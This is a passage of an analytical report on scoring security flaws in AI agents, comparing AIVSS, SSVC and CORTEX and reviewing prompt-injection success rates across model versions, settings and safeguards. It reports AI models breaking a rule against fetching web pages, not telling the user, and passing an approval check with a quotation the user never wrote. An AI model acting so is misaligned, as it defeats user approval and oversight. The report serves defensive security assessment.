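Averaging could lower a flaw's score when the agent had limited capabilities. *Beyond the Mandate* calculates an AIVSS score of 6.3 for a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9, which implies a factor total of 4. Under version 0.8, the same threat would score 9.3, because capabilities can now only raise the score.

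Neither choice is obviously wrong. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a server is severe even if the model on it can do very little, which supports the newer formula. But CVSS base scores assume the worst case, and an agent's limited capabilities may be a good reason to lower them. An organisation that stores AIVSS scores needs to record the version with each one, or it may compare a 6.8 with a 9.4 without realising that they describe the same risk.

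### Ten equal factors

All ten factors count equally, yet OWASP's document has a table of the factors that matter most for each risk. For tool misuse, they are autonomy, tools and language. For untraceability, where staff can't reconstruct what an agent did because logs are missing, they are opacity, identity and non-determinism.

The formula doesn't use this table, and its results can contradict it. For example, the same logging flaw, with a base score of 5.3, could occur in two agents. One agent has full marks on the three factors that matter for untraceability and zero on the rest, so its total is 3 and its score is 6.7. The other has zero on those three and full marks on the other seven, so it scores 8.5, even though staff can trace everything it does.

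Equal weights also make important restrictions look minor. If a developer had to approve every command the coding agent ran, the agent's autonomy value would fall from 0.5 to 0, but its score for the word-pattern flaw would fall only from 9.4 to 9.1, which is still critical. The score would fall this little even if developers checked each command carefully, which they might not do.

Tool access can also count twice. OWASP tells assessors to consider everything a compromised agent could reach through its tools when they set the CVSS 4.0 metrics for damage to other systems. If they do, powerful tools raise B, and the tools factor then raises the score again. An assessor who starts from a vendor's published base score may avoid this, but then two careful assessors could score the same deployment differently.

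None of the factors measures who can send content to the agent. The context factor comes closest, but it measures how widely the agent draws on its surroundings, not whether strangers can put text there. If the company blocked outside email from reaching its mail assistant, F could stay at 6 even though an attacker would have lost the easiest way to attack it.

### Does the total belong to the agent or the flaw?

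An organisation that kept F in its inventory could avoid some of these problems by treating the recorded total as a maximum, then removing the factors that each flaw can't involve.

OWASP's document partly supports this approach. The definitions describe the system, but the document calls the increase from F "vulnerability-specific", and its standard report format records all ten factors under each finding. In one scenario, an attacker plants malicious code in a software library, and the code runs when the agent starts. The language and context factors both get 0 because the attack uses neither, regardless of what the agent can do with them.

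But in other examples the assessors changed what the factors mean. Persistence should measure the agent's memory, but in the logging example they gave it half a point because the gaps in the logs last until someone fixes the defect. They gave a scenario about a faked identity a full point for opacity because the deception is hard to detect, not because the agent's decisions are hard to trace. Someone who copied either score into an inventory would record a fact about the flaw as if it described the agent.

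Recording the ten separate scores, with the reason for each, would be safer than recording only a total of 9. An analyst could then tell whether "persistence: 1" refers to stored customer conversations or a few display preferences, and decide whether an attacker exploiting a new flaw could use them.

### Limits on mitigation

Because M multiplies the whole score, strong mitigation limits it to 6.7, which is medium, even for a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over the system. A flaw in the coding agent with a base score of 9.4 would score 9.9 without safeguards and 6.6 with strong ones. Mitigation can therefore bring the result below the CVSS score, although OWASP describes that score as a floor.

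Safeguards count as strong only if they are effective, tested and consistently enforced. Partial mitigation includes safeguards that nobody has tested against realistic attacks. The multiplier for partial mitigation is 0.83, which limits every score to 8.3, so an untested filter is enough to remove all critical ratings from a system.

The limit can also be too strict. If the company blocks the word pattern everywhere it could enter the coding agent and tests the block thoroughly, the agent's score falls only to 6.3, still above the unprotected help bot's 6.0.

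OWASP justifies the minimum of 0.67 by arguing that no safeguard can anticipate everything an unpredictable agent might do. It calls the value a "provisional anchor" that the designers chose by consensus, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. Better data could improve the number, but a single multiplier would still treat safeguards as equally effective against every attack, when a filter that stops one attack may do nothing against another.

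### Patch the flaw or restrict the agent?

OWASP treats a very large increase from the base score to the final score as a sign of a problem with the deployment. In its example of an attacker gradually changing an assistant's goals, the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises organisations to restrict the agent by limiting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight, rather than concentrating on a patch.

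This is good advice for prompt injection, which often can't be fully patched. Restrictions also protect against later flaws of the same kind. If a company reduced the coding agent's total from 9 to 6, the agent's score for the word-pattern flaw would fall from 9.4 to 7.9, and its other flaws would matter less too.

The document goes further and warns that patching without restricting the agent will not materially reduce the risk. That can't be true of an ordinary software flaw with a complete fix. If the coding agent contains a faulty library, installing the corrected version removes the flaw, and there is nothing left to score. A security team should not postpone an available patch while it debates how much memory the agent should have.

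### A decision table instead of a formula

A planned companion to AIVSS would use SSVC, which relies on a decision table instead of arithmetic. The contributor ahouseholder (2025) opened the proposal, *AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, in CERT/CC's SSVC project in November 2025, and it was still marked as work in progress in January 2026. OWASP intends organisations to use the two methods together, with the decision table turning severity into an action.

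CERT/CC's *AIVSS* page sets out a table with three questions. The first is whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. The second, the agentic impact level, sorts systems into three classes:

- A copilot has heavily constrained actions, needs human oversight and has no right to run code.
- A specialist has significant autonomy within a defined area and can use powerful tools.
- A prime mover has broad autonomy and can direct other systems or change its own logic.

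The third question, on systemic impact, is how much damage could occur through the systems and data the agent can affect. The possible answers are contained, significant or critical.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* page explains that organisations should assess the agentic impact level for a whole system, not again for every flaw, so the rating is designed to be kept on file. The draft bases the level on twelve questions in three groups: what the agent can do, how it adapts to its environment, and how predictable it is. With three possible answers to each question, a single table of every combination would need more than 530,000 rows, so the draft uses smaller tables to combine the answers in stages.

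For the three deployments, with plausible answers, the draft gives these actions:

| Deployment | Agentic impact level | Systemic impact | No known exploit | Public demonstration | Active attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help bot | Copilot | Contained | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Mail assistant | Specialist | Significant | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Coding agent | Prime mover | Significant | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

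Evidence of attacks matters much more in this table than in the AIVSS formula, but it is the only information about the flaw that the table uses. The table leaves out technical severity, and it drops the questions about network exposure and automation from SSVC's general tree. A flaw that crashes the coding agent and one that exposes its credentials would get the same action if both had public demonstrations. An analyst would have to screen out irrelevant flaws before using the table, or combine it with a severity score.

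Assessors can also disagree about which class a system belongs to. The mail assistant fits the definition of a copilot because it can't run code and an employee must press send. But an assessor who uses the smaller tables and rates it as moderately capable, connected to its environment and somewhat unpredictable would class it as a specialist. For a flaw with a public demonstration, that changes the action from scheduled to out-of-cycle.

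In *Changes to Agentic Impact Level component decision tables*, ahouseholder plans to reduce the current draft's twelve factors to ten, adding the right to execute code and access to critical systems while removing opacity and awareness of context. The additions would help with scoring because they describe permissions that staff can check. Organisations would need to reassess, at least in part, any ratings based on the current draft.

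### Sorting instead of scoring

*AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a web tool based on a related AIVSS-SSVC method, also avoids arithmetic. For each AI system, staff record whether each of ten agent risks is present, absent, uncertain or not yet evaluated. When a new CVE appears, they link it to the affected systems and the risks it involves. The tool removes combinations where the risk is absent and sorts the rest by risk status, then by CVSS severity.

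Linking a flaw to particular risks is useful because it shows how the flaw relates to a given deployment. If a new flaw concerns tool misuse and the help bot has no tools, the flaw can be excluded for that bot, whatever its CVSS score.

The sorting order is also a problem because it puts confirmed risks first, then uncertain ones, then those nobody has evaluated. A low-severity flaw linked to a confirmed risk therefore ranks above a critical flaw in a system that staff haven't assessed. As a result, an organisation with an incomplete inventory could postpone fixing its most dangerous flaws. CVSS 4.0, by contrast, uses worst-case values when information is missing.

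### CORTEX

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader composite score for AI failures. It uses records of more than 1,200 incidents to define 29 groups of vulnerabilities, which cover technical weaknesses, compliance problems and harm after deployment.

The score starts with likelihood multiplied by impact, adjusted so that severe outcomes count more heavily. It then adds modifiers for the sensitivity of the setting, the system's regulatory tier, its technical exposure, its deployment conditions and the risk that remains after safeguards. A final stage represents uncertainty by combining probabilities and running simulations with varied inputs. This can show whether there is a small chance of disaster despite a moderate score, which neither AIVSS nor a decision table does.

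CORTEX's breadth is a disadvantage when scoring a new flaw. A regulatory tier reflects legal duties and can be high for a system that attackers can barely reach, as with the loan model above. CORTEX also covers failures with no attacker, such as a model becoming less accurate as conditions change. An organisation comparing all its AI risks might want these in one score, but a security team deciding what to patch tonight would have to separate them.

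The simulations can't correct poor estimates of likelihood either. Past incidents may help estimate how often a familiar kind of failure occurs, but they provide little evidence about a newly disclosed flaw.

### Do the scores match experts' judgments or real attacks?

The evidence for AIVSS is thin. *Beyond the Mandate* applies version 0.5 to 48 threats to the payment protocol and rates eight of them high. This shows that people can use the method on a real protocol, but not that it ranks threats correctly. Version 0.8 has since replaced the formula.

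OWASP surveyed contributors in December 2025 about the relative severity of its ten agent risks, and describes the results as an external validation signal. But the contributors were not outsiders, and they ranked general categories without testing the formula on actual flaws. Their answers also differ from the document's worked scores. They placed the manipulation of an agent's goals among the most severe risks, while the document's example of it has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten. This difference doesn't support the formula, but it doesn't disprove it either, since the example describes a fairly harmless attack.

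The contributors' average ratings were close together, differing by at most 31% of the scale. OWASP takes this as evidence that the risks depend on one another and that a "weighted, multi-factor" score is appropriate. But the contributors might also have given similar ratings because the categories are too broad to compare. The formula also doesn't weight its factors.

Apparently no one has published a test of whether AIVSS, the SSVC companion or CORTEX identifies the deployments that attackers later compromise. CORTEX bases its categories on past incidents, but that doesn't show whether it can identify later compromises. General scoring systems have had more scrutiny. For example, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compares four of them. A similar study of AI scoring systems would need records of each deployment's model, tools and data at the time of disclosure, and reliable information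 about which deployments attackers tried to compromise and which attempts succeeded.

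## When does the score depend on the model version?

The version number of an installed software package usually shows whether a deployment has a known flaw in that package. PyTorch, an open-source library for building and running AI models, had such a flaw in 2025. Developers save models as files, and a tampered file can run commands on the computer that loads it. PyTorch had a restricted loading setting that was supposed to prevent this. According to the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, PyTorch's documentation treated the setting as safe, but the researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a tampered file could run commands anyway.

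INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 under version 3. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and version 2.6.0 as fixed. A company with an accurate component list can identify its affected deployments in minutes, but it then has to check which of them load model files from outsiders. The coding agent might do so if it downloads a model while testing a project, but the help bot probably doesn't if its model runs on a provider's servers.

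Even in this simple case, a record can become wrong. A team that had listed the restricted setting as a safeguard would have had to stop relying on it as soon as the flaw became public.

### A success rate instead of a yes or no

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack on the same version can succeed once and fail the next time. A flaw in a model's behaviour therefore has no clear boundary between affected and unaffected versions.

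*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the organisers later replayed successful attacks against the same models they had worked on, many failed. Even a genuine demonstration of a flaw is therefore weak evidence of how often the attack succeeds.

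Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chances, though by less than in the earlier calculation, which assumed independent attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test got through 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the last figure would be about 99%. The lower figure suggests that the average combines situations where the attack works easily with others where it hardly ever works, and a company's own deployment could be either kind.

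CVSS has no metric for an attack's success rate. The closest is attack complexity, which can only be low or high. In the CVSS 3.1 calculation for the mail assistant, changing complexity from low to high lowers the score from 9.3 to 7.5. If a new model cuts an attack's success rate from 40% to 10%, the analyst must either leave the score unchanged or lower it by 1.8 points.

### The same attacks on newer models

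Developers publish success rates in system cards, documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both give results from Gray Swan, which replayed attacks from its competitions against older and newer models in the same scenarios:

| Model | Attacks in the test | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
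|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,804 | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,804 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | 8.5% |

Each company's newest model in the table is much harder to attack than its predecessors. The table is less useful for comparing the companies, because OpenAI had Astra tested with safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its protections against prompt injection. Astra's safeguards may also explain part of its improvement over Sol.

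OpenAI reports a larger improvement against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. Its indirect prompt injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. But OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the result may overstate how well Astra resists other attackers.

An inventory entry of just "GPT-5.6" would be too vague because that name covers three models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna on the indirect tests. These differences are small, but a flaw could affect one model much more than the others.

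Newer models don't always do better on safety tests. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, the model scored between two predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Retraining can also undo an earlier fix, so OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing.

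The ranking can depend on the attacker too. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, or 8,000 per model. Anthropic reports results for an older and a stronger version of Shade, here with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on and without prompt injection safeguards:

| Model | Success rate, older attacker | Success rate, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
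| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

A company moving from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would have seen a large improvement against the older attacker and a slight decline against the stronger one. Both attackers trained on the test scenarios, which real attackers can seldom do, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting attacks on a deployment.

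Changes to a test can also look like changes to a model. When Anthropic launched Opus 5, its attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0% within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, after the benchmark gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios. On the September tests, the newer Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0%, almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's. Comparing that 1.0% with Opus 5's launch figure would make the reduction look like only half.

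### One name, several models

To use figures like these, a company has to know which model version it runs. Providers may offer a fixed name for one version and a general name that they redirect to newer versions. A deployment that uses the general name gets improvements automatically, but its inventory entry can become outdated even if the company changes nothing. If the word-pattern flaw affects only one version, the coding agent may have stopped using that version before the disclosure, or may start using it the week after staff decide the flaw doesn't apply.

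A product name can stay the same while the model version changes. OpenAI warns that the comparison figures for older models in its Astra card may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that 5.2 replaced it on 9 November. A company that reviewed its inventory every three months could have missed 5.1.

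Choosing a fixed version delays the problem, since providers eventually retire old models. They usually give notice, but a model can also become unavailable suddenly. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. Customers had to use another model or go without one, and those that switched had little time to reassess their deployments.

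Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so a flaw found in Mythos is likely to exist in Fable too. But Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which may block some ways of exploiting the flaw.

### When another model answers

Different models can also answer requests sent to the same model name. Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5.1 with classifiers, programs that look for risky content. If a classifier flags a request as too close to hacking, the older Opus 4.8 may answer it instead. A similar fallback for biology uses Opus 5.

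In the test with the stronger version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. This implies nearly nine in ten of the requests Opus 4.8 handled led to a successful attack. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to one. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the classifiers had removed the requests that looked most like hacking.

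Fallback to Opus 4.8 also mattered in a browser test, though it happened much less often. Opus 4.8 handled 11% of the 1,100 attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Fallback made no visible difference on the Gray Swan benchmark, where one attack succeeded in 1,653 runs through the fallback and four succeeded in 5,471 runs through Fable 5.1.

A company that lists its coding agent's model as "Fable 5.1" could ignore a flaw in Opus 4.8 even though the agent falls back to Opus 4.8 for much of its work. The company's inventory needs to include any fallback models and what triggers them. Logs of which model answered each request would also help, if the provider supplies that information.

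*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, because of routing, outside professional testers of Fable 5 also couldn't readily tell which model had answered. After a researcher reported getting harmful answers from Fable 5, Anthropic found that some had not come from that model, according to SecurityWeek. A deployer who matched the researcher's report to its inventory by model name might have investigated the wrong systems.

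Customers of finished products may know even less, because a vendor may not name the model inside its product and can replace it between the customer's reviews. When someone discloses a flaw in a model version, the customer has to ask the vendor whether the product uses that version. Until the vendor answers, it is safest to assume that it does.

### Changes that leave the version alone

A deployment's behaviour can change even when the model doesn't, because it also depends on the system prompt, the operator's instructions that usually begin each request. Anthropic largely dealt with some safety problems in Mythos 5's generation by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service. It also found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's system prompt than through the API without one. A company that builds its own product on the model writes its own system prompt,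 so it can't assume it gets the same protection.

Settings also matter. Anthropic changed a default so that its latest models reason step by step before answering unless the customer turns this off. Gray Swan's specialists missed the change and labelled some runs "without thinking" when thinking was on, so an ordinary customer could miss it too. In corrected tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.18% of 2,800 attempts with thinking and 3.57% without.

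Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, can make the model more resistant to attack. Meta fine-tuned its SecAlign model to resist prompt injection, and attackers succeeded less than 5% of the time in earlier tests. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports a 32% success rate against the same model for more varied attacks, which people had written for a contest involving a simulated email assistant. The fine-tuning probably helped, but the low published rate applied only to the kinds of attack in the earlier tests.

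Fine-tuning can also spread a weakness. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studied attacks that can overload a service by making a model produce extremely long answers. Attacks built for one version of Llama worked much less well on other Llama variants, but they transferred strongly to models fine-tuned on the same data. For this flaw, shared fine-tuning data predicted whether an attack would work better than model family did.

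These results show why a company that fine-tunes the help bot on its own customer correspondence should treat the fine-tuned model as a new version, though they don't show what effect that fine-tuning would have. The provider's published rates describe the original model, and a scanner that recognises only the provider's model name would not distinguish the two.

### Do attacks carry over anyway?

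If most attacks work on most models, a company could reasonably ignore versions and treat every deployment as vulnerable. Dziemian and colleagues found some evidence that attacks transfer this way when they replayed 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack in the competition, but the 44 attacks that had succeeded against it had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

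*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a similar pattern. On average, 82.5% of the tasks in which an attack hijacked a GPT-5 agent could also be hijacked in agents running other models. For attacks on DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model in these tests, the average was 39.1%. Part of this difference is expected, because models that resist few attacks will also fall to many attacks developed against other models.

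Attacks that work on weak models seldom work on the strongest ones. Of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) tested text hidden in scientific papers to raise the scores AI reviewers gave the papers. Attacks tuned against a DeepSeek model raised GPT-5's scores by 0.15 points, while attacks tuned against GPT-5 raised DeepSeek's by 2.72.

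Comparing generations of the same model family is more useful for scoring. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal changes, but the study didn't measure how often. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks, they succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it was in the competition and some of the attacks were designed to beat it. But the researchers kept at most nine attacks per model in each scenario, so no more than 369 of the 2,679 were designed for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked on it again, its rate on the remaining attacks would be about 36%. The newer model's rate on them is at most 19%, so it was more resistant, though far from immune.

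Abdelnabi and colleagues also found that newer models resisted more attacks, but that some attacks still worked. Participants in their contest wrote attacks against GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-3 between December 2024 and April 2025. The researchers later replayed attacks unchanged on models that had not been in the contest. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 22.8% on GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning. The models also differed in size and settings, so newer training can't explain all of the improvement.

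An attack pattern can still work after its original wording stops working. The researchers used an AI model to write 500 new attacks based on patterns from the contest, without revising those that failed. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. A company that blocked the contest's original messages would still be exposed to new ones of the same kind.

Attacks automatically tuned to one model are more likely to depend on the version. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) reports that an existing method that uses a model's internal workings succeeded 58.6% of the time on the model it was tuned for and 5.55% on Llama 3.1. The paper's own method, designed to produce attacks that carry over, fell less, from 71.6% to 44.4%. Even an automatically generated attack may therefore work on several versions if it is designed to.

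The objection is mostly right about ordinary prompt injection. A company can assume that any model will sometimes follow instructions planted in an email, and that a flaw reported in a strong model probably affects the weaker models in its inventory. It shouldn't assume that a flaw reported in a weak model affects the stronger ones. The model version still matters a great deal for the word-pattern flaw, a hidden trigger planted in training, and many attacks tuned to a single model. It also affects how many attempts an attacker will probably need, even when the weakness persists.

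### Ratings made under an earlier model

A new model doesn't change who can send mail to the mail assistant or which files the assistant can open, so exposure and impact ratings based on those facts can stay the same after an upgrade. Ratings that depend on how the old model behaved need to be reassessed.

The impact rating can depend on the model version. In the hardest level of the email contest, the attacker had to make the assistant find a figure in another message and send it out. Attackers had less success with Phi-3 at this level, probably because the task was more complicated. If a company gave its mail assistant a low impact rating because the model performed poorly on such tasks, a more capable replacement could make that rating too low, even if the new model resisted more attacks.

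Safeguards may also fail when the model changes. *AEGIS* (2025) automatically developed instructions that help a model recognise prompt injection. Instructions tuned for GPT-4.1-mini detected 84% of attacks on that model and 98% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 15% on the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. A company that switched to a cheaper model and kept the same instructions could lose most of its protection.

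Under AIVSS, a tested block on the word pattern lowered the coding agent's score from 9.4 to 6.3. If that block relies on a model to recognise the pattern, replacing the model leaves the block untested in its current form. It would then count as partial mitigation at best, and the score would rise to 7.8 until someone repeated the test. A simple filter that removes the pattern before it reaches any model would keep its credit when the model is replaced, because the filter works the same whichever model comes after it.

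## When does the score depend on the tools the system can use?

A successful prompt injection gives an attacker some control over what the model writes next. In the help bot, one visitor sees a wrong answer. The mail assistant can open a confidential document and copy it into a draft, and the coding agent can change code that the company later runs or sells. The attacker's text and the model could be identical in all three. The harm differs because the software around the model carries out only the actions its tools allow, so tool access limits what this kind of attack can do.

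An impact rating on file may already reflect that limit, but usually in a single word such as "high". An analyst needs the details behind that rating to score a new flaw.

### Four properties of tool access

The score depends most on which tools the deployment has, whether each tool can change things or only read them, whose permissions the tool uses, and whether a person must approve an action before it happens.

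| Property | Help bot | Mail assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | None | Search and open mail and documents, save drafts | Change files, run commands, download packages |
| Read or write | Neither | Reads widely, writes only drafts | Both |
| Whose permissions | None needed | Those of the employee using it | Those of the developer using it |
| Approval | Nothing to approve | An employee must press send | None for commands |

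The list of tools should come from what the software permits, because instructions to the model are a much weaker limit. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes a case from internal use in which the model was instructed not to fetch web pages from the command line. When the approved web tool couldn't open a page, the model used the command line anyway. In its reasoning, it mentioned the rule and then argued that the rule didn't apply, and it didn't tell the user what it had done. An inventory entry reading "no web access outside the approved tool" would have been wrong for that deployment, because an agent that can run commands can reach the web unless the network blocks it.

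Read-only tools are safer than tools that write, but they can still leak data. A tool that opens web pages can send out confidential text in the address it requests, as the picture display described earlier could. A document search can't leak this way if it has no way to send anything out, and a web reader can't if the system holds no secrets, but a deployment that combines a web reader with a search over confidential documents can. Rating each tool separately and keeping the highest rating would miss this, so the scorer has to consider the tools together.

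Permissions can matter more than tools. Suppose one company's mail assistant works with the permissions of whoever is using it, while another's uses a single service account that can open every mailbox. Both assistants have the same tools, but a flaw that leaks mail exposes one person's messages in the first company and potentially everyone's in the second. In the first company, the harm also depends on whether the attacker reaches a trainee or the finance director, so a single rating for the whole deployment has to assume it is the finance director.

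Approval protects the company only if the person sees the action before the assistant takes it. In the prompt injection competition described earlier, Gray Swan counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user, and participants succeeded 8,648 times. An employee who reads the assistant's final answer and finds nothing wrong has therefore not approved the actions the assistant took to produce it.

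The software also has to receive the approval through a channel the model can't fake. Anthropic reports that during internal use of Fable 5.1, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model satisfied it with a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found this kind of workaround in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and no attacker was involved. But an attacker who controls a model's output could exploit the same gap. An inventory that records "approval required" should also record what enforces that requirement.

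### One model in several settings

Tools set the limit on harm, and the setting in which a model uses them also seems to affect how often attacks succeed. The best evidence comes from tests that keep the model the same and change the setting. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes results for the older Opus 4.8 in three settings: writing code, operating a computer by looking at its screen and clicking, and using a web browser. These are the results with step-by-step reasoning switched on:

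| Setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,000 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40, then 15 with safeguards |
| Computer use | 2,800 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14, then 8 with safeguards |
| Browser | 1,290 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129, then 1 with safeguards |

Without safeguards, attacks succeeded more than four times as often in the browser as in coding. With reasoning switched off, the rates were nearly equal, at 17.8% in the browser and 17.44% in coding, while the success rate in computer use fell to 6.21%.

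The attackers also differed between settings. In coding, Gray Swan tuned its Shade attacker on earlier models and then ran it on newer ones. In computer use, Gray Swan tuned the attacker directly on the test cases. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, in environments chosen so that the model always saw the attack. Some of the difference in results between settings may come from these choices.

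Gray Swan's benchmark compares settings more fairly because its attacks all come from the same series of public competitions. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it called tools directly, without a screen. The older Opus 4.8 answered instead in about half of the coding runs and in under 10% of the others, but as the previous section explained, this made no visible difference on this benchmark.

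An earlier model, Opus 4.6, showed a larger gap between coding and computer use. According to VentureBeat, all attacks on it in a restricted coding environment failed, even with 200 attempts. In computer use, 17.8% succeeded on the first attempt. Within 200 attempts, 78.6% succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in Anthropic's later tests. If this test also had 14, each scenario accounts for about seven percentage points, so the effect of the safeguards is uncertain.

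A company shouldn't record as a fact that coding agents are the safest, because their low attack success rates may not hold against a stronger attacker. With Sonnet 5's reasoning on, the usual attackers' success rates were 0.3% in coding, 2.25% in computer use and 0.28% in the browser. With a stronger version of Shade as the attacker, the coding rate rose to 19.47%. Nobody has reported results in these tests for an equally strengthened attacker in computer use or the browser, so the low rates there may not last either.

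Attacks can succeed often and still do little harm. Anthropic manually reviewed the successful browser attacks from its September test and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. A coding agent can be the more urgent deployment, even if attacks on it succeed less often, if they let the attacker run commands.

Many organisations will have no figures of this kind for their own model. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers and found that Anthropic had published injection results for Opus 4.8 in four settings. OpenAI had published results for GPT-5.5 in only one setting, connectors to outside services, and Google had published none for Gemini 3. Meta used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 agent tasks. For the later GPT-5.6, TechRepublic reports that attacks typed directly into the chat seldom worked, while attacks through tools and outside content succeeded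 more often. Testing the chat model without tools is therefore a poor substitute for testing it with them.

### What safeguards change

Anthropic's auto mode combines two safeguards. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. A second program can then block a dangerous action.

The safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 by 70% in coding, 28% in computer use and more than 99% in the browser. The browser test used full auto mode while the other two used only the probes, which probably explains part of the difference. Safeguards of the same kind can also vary a lot in quality, so an inventory entry that records only the presence of a prompt injection filter doesn't show how well it works. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model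 alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

In the September browser test, none of the 1,100 attempts to attack Fable 5.1 succeeded in auto mode, while 2.64% succeeded without safeguards. Even if the attempts were all independent, a true success rate as high as 0.3% could plausibly produce no successes in a sample that size. The attacks also came from tests against the older Opus 4.7, so the result is weak evidence of how auto mode would perform against attacks designed to get past it.

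The stronger coding attacker gives a better idea of what happens under pressure:

| Model, with reasoning on | Success without probes | Success with probes | Scenarios with at least one success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes cut successful attempts by four fifths against Opus 5 but by only about a fifth against Sonnet 5, so no single reduction in the score for having a filter would fit both models. Given 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario. The safeguards are still worth having, because real attackers rarely get that many attempts unnoticed.

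Safeguards such as probes reduce the chance of harm but don't change the worst outcome. If a coding agent can run any command, a prompt injection that gets past the probes can still make it run any command. Removing that tool, or confining it to a machine with no stored credentials, would make the worst outcome less severe. An analyst can consider safeguards when deciding how soon to act, but should lower the impact score only when the tools or permissions have changed.

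### A flaw in the connector

All of this assumes that the attacker acts through the model. A flaw in the software that connects the model to its tools can let an attacker bypass every limit in the table of four properties.

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that searches a calendar or a customer database, and an AI application connects to it as a client. Some applications can connect only to servers on the same computer, so developers wrote mcp-remote, a program that passes messages between these applications and servers elsewhere.

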